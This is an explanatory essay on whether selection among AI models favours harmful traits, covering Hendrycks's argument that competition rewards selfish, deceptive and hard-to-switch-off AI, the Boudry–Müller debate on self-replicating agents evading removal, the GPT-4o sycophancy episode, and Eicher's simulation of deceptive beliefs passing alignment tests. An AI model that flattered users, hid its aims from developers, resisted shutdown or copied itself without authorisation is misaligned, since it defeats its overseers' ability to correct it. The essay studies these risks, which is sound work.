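A new model can inherit traits from an existing one when a developer fine-tunes the existing model, reuses its data or design, or trains the new model on its answers. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses the term "Lamarckian" for cases in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. Later models can therefore inherit what earlier ones learned through gradient training, as in population-based training.

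AI models can inherit traits from other models in ways that are hard to see. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues made a language model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, and the copy also came to prefer owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins. This is good evidence that related models can inherit unintended traits, but the experiment involved no selection.

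Companies also borrow ideas from rivals' models, so a new model can have many parents. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection is weaker when lines of descent mix in this way. bturtel, in *Darwin's LLMs*, replies in effect that whole models are the wrong unit of selection, because developers copy particular traits and patterns of weights. That may be right, but an observer would then have to trace each trait across companies that keep most of their training data secret.

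Whether models reproduce at different rates depends on what counts as offspring. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) counts running instances, which earn money and attention that can support more instances. By this measure, models clearly reproduce at different rates, since a popular model runs in more copies than an unpopular one. The paper estimates that AI currently goes through 25 to 120 generations per human generation, or roughly one to four a year. If only successor models count, there are very few offspring. A company with one main product usually gives it one successor, however popular it was, and chance can easily outweigh selection in such a small population.

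### What users and developers have kept

The best-documented case involves GPT-4o, the standard model in OpenAI's ChatGPT in early 2025. That April, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small trial with users had gone well and OpenAI released the update.

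Gradient training and selection both played a part here. The ratings were part of the reward, so gradient training alone could have produced the flattery. But OpenAI also used the user trial to help decide which version to release, which is a form of selection. Withdrawing the released version was also selection, but against the flattery.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some of whom had grown attached to the older model's warm manner. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and kept it until February 2026. It also made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too formal. Users therefore kept a model available because of a trait, and the trait spread to another model, but it spread because OpenAI's developers added it deliberately, which is closer to product design than to inheritance.

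There is also evidence of selection for safer models. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* cites Will Rinehart's observation that successive models score better on alignment tests, and attributes the improvement to companies retraining models that misbehave. However, scores could also have risen because training methods improved or models became better at recognising when they are being tested.

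Experiments can separate the effects of selection and training more easily than market data can. In a 2025 study by Batu El and James Zou, described by Pilgrim and colleagues, agents fine-tuned to win an audience's approval in competition became more harmful in other ways. No agents were copied or culled, so this was an effect of training.

To measure selection among real models, a company could publish the traits of both the candidates it released and the ones it rejected. Suppose three of ten candidates flatter users, and the company releases two of those three and no others. Random choice would produce this result about 7% of the time (3/10 × 2/9), so one case would be weak evidence of selection for flattery, but the same pattern over several releases would be strong evidence.

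### Hendrycks's argument from competition

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will favour AI systems that are selfish, deceptive and inclined to gain power. He calls an AI selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends this.

The argument begins with competition between companies and between armed forces. A company whose AI acts without waiting for human approval can work faster and more cheaply, so its competitors must do the same or fall behind. As a result, people hand over more decisions to AI and check fewer of them. There are also many different AI agents, developers imitate the successful ones, and some spread more than others, which satisfies Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

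Hendrycks then considers which traits would help an agent spread, such as being useful or merely seeming useful. An agent that is hard to switch off will outlast one that its owner can easily replace, and one with more money and influence can achieve more. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it.

In nature, altruism evolves mainly towards relatives and towards partners who can return a favour. Boudry and Friederich summarise the argument that neither kinship nor reciprocity is likely between people and AIs that surpass them. AI generations can also be very short, so harmful traits could build up before anyone responds.

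How much an agent gains by breaking rules depends on enforcement. Suppose an agent gains 10 by breaking a rule and loses 100 if it is caught. If the chance of being caught is $q$, the expected gain is $10-100q$, which is positive only when $q$ is below 10%. Competition therefore favours rule-breaking agents only where oversight is weak, so the argument that it will favour them depends largely on the claim that companies will cut oversight to save money.

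### The comparison with domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. People have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. So the conditions alone do not predict selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks moves from this minimal definition of natural selection to a narrower one, blind selection, in which nobody chooses what survives.

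Under one definition, a population is domesticated when people control its reproduction. Today's AI models meet that definition, since people decide which ones to develop, release and drop. Engineers also make large, deliberate changes to models and partly foresee the effects, whereas typical Darwinian evolution proceeds by small, undirected changes.

A domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Some breeders selected dogs for fighting, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. The outcome depends on what the people in charge want and how well they can tell which traits they are selecting.

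An AI that understood the selection criteria might hide its selfishness from its developers. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They also know of no compelling reason to expect deception to build up over many generations without developers acting against it.

The digital organisms in Avida are a partial counterexample, since they evolved to evade Charles Ofria's test with no prior motive to deceive. But those organisms could copy themselves, whereas companies normally make the copies of released models.

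Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that autonomous reproduction would be dangerous. If AIs "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power, selection could favour the traits he fears. Even then, the AIs might plan their own development, in which case their evolution would not be blind.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a situation in between, where people decide which AIs receive computing power but the AIs design their own descendants. People still control selection but no longer variation, so they can choose only among the designs the AIs offer.

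### The 2026 exchange

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They believe AI development is moving towards an ecosystem. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Boudry objects that these agents reproduce mainly according to their scores on coding tests that people chose.

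Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about whether breeding AI is safe. Müller and colleagues argue that developers select AI for intelligence, which may make it harder to control, while farmers select animals for traits such as fur or milk, which do not have this effect. Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than people and are no harder to control than before. This is a weak comparison, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, while a coding agent can run commands on a computer.

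Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify the model. Müller and colleagues warn that platforms may then select models for engagement, and criminals may select them for attacks. Boudry compares this to many dog breeders with different aims, which makes it less likely that all lines will develop the same selfish traits. But independent choices can still push models in the same direction if people share a taste. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI sycophantic instead of domineering, and that the danger is that it confirms people's unrealistic beliefs.

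Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers must judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare disasters easy to miss. For example, if a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests will miss the problem about 90% of the time, but a million uses will produce about ten failures.

They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but the abilities could make an ecosystem possible. Because the possible harm is so great, they want regulation before the risk is certain.

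Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that language models only appear to deceive, because their future copies do not depend on whether they deceive anyone. That seems too strong, because misleading people does affect which traits spread if flattery or false confidence wins users and developers build successors from the models that users prefer. The GPT-4o update partly supports this account, since users' approval helped a flattering version get released, but OpenAI soon withdrew it.

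The two sides are closer on policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but expects any that escape to start an arms race with defenders, as computer viruses did, rather than end the world. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to remove such agents would favour those best at evading removal, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds.

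Selection can also do harm without making any agent selfish. In the arithmetic market, for example, accuracy collapsed although no agent was pursuing its own interest. Pilgrim and colleagues list a 2026 article by Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, among the warnings about uncontrolled AI evolution.

### A model of imperfect alignment tests

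A developer who wants safe models can still select harmful ones if the safety test is imperfect. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates populations in which each model holds a set of "beliefs", pieces of information that influence its behaviour. Each belief has an alignment signal $a$, which affects the model's test score, and a true value $v$, the belief's effect on the world. A belief is deceptive if $a$ is positive and $v$ is negative.

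The simulation copies models according to their test scores alone. A model with score $F$ becomes a parent with probability proportional to $e^{\beta F}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of selection. With $\beta=15$, a model that scores 0.5 is about 20 times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 0.3. With $\beta=1$, it is only 1.2 times as likely.

In the simplest version, $v$ and $a$ follow a normal distribution with averages of zero and correlation $\rho$. Only their signs matter for counting deceptive beliefs, so both can have a standard deviation of 1:

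$$v=Z_1,\qquad a=\rho Z_1+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z_2$$

Here $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. If each belief is a point on a plane with these coordinates, every direction from the centre is equally likely, and the share of beliefs in any wedge is its angle divided by $2\pi$. Deceptive beliefs fill the wedge to the left of the line $v=0$ and above the line $a=0$. When $\rho=0$, the lines are perpendicular and the wedge has an angle of $\pi/2$. A positive correlation tilts the line $a=0$ and narrows the wedge by $\arcsin\rho$. The starting share of deceptive beliefs is therefore

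$$R=\frac{\pi/2-\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}=\frac14-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

This gives 1/6 at $\rho=0.5$ and about 0.10 at $\rho=0.8$. Half of all beliefs have a positive signal, so a third of the beliefs that look good on the test are deceptive at $\rho=0.5$, and about a fifth are at $\rho=0.8$.

Selection raised the deceptive share from an expected 25% to about 35% when there was no correlation, but the share was zero when the correlation was perfect. Stronger selection mostly made populations settle faster and had little effect on their final state.

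Eicher then drew beliefs from benign, deceptive and neutral clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs had the same average signal, 0.7, but opposite average values. Neutral beliefs had a weak signal. When 10% of the beliefs were deceptive at the start, about 32% were deceptive at the end.

The 32% includes beliefs from any cluster that have a positive signal and negative value, so this is not quite a threefold increase. For example, if signals and values in the neutral cluster varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 28% of neutral beliefs would count as deceptive from the start. Selection can also increase the deceptive cluster's share of the population without favouring it over the benign one. If the population began with 10% deceptive, 45% benign and 45% neutral beliefs, removing all the neutral ones would raise the deceptive share to 18%.

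Random mutations raised test scores by 38% under strong selection, but true value stayed slightly negative. Eicher tried several remedies:

| Change from the baseline | Test score | True value | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better evaluators | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −4.4 points |
| Better evaluators, changing tests and mutation | No significant change | +0.122 | −8.7 points |

Changing the tests to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and lowered true value by 0.060. The combination of all three parts worked best, but Eicher did not test the parts in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

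The simulation treats beliefs as independent tokens and takes a weighted average of their effects on the score. Every model holds the same number of beliefs, and all evaluators are alike. In a real model, beliefs interact. For example, a model that recognises a test may act differently on its other beliefs.

The simulation also has no direct penalty for harmful beliefs. It doesn't include withdrawals of models that cause damage, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update. Adding them would probably reduce the deceptive share, at least when people notice the harm.

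The models in Eicher's simulation do not learn by gradient training. If developers trained a model on the same test scores, gradient training would also strengthen beliefs with a positive signal, whatever their true value. To find out what selection between models adds, researchers could give every model the same gradient training and run the simulation once with copying and once without, as Krueger and colleagues did with their news recommenders.
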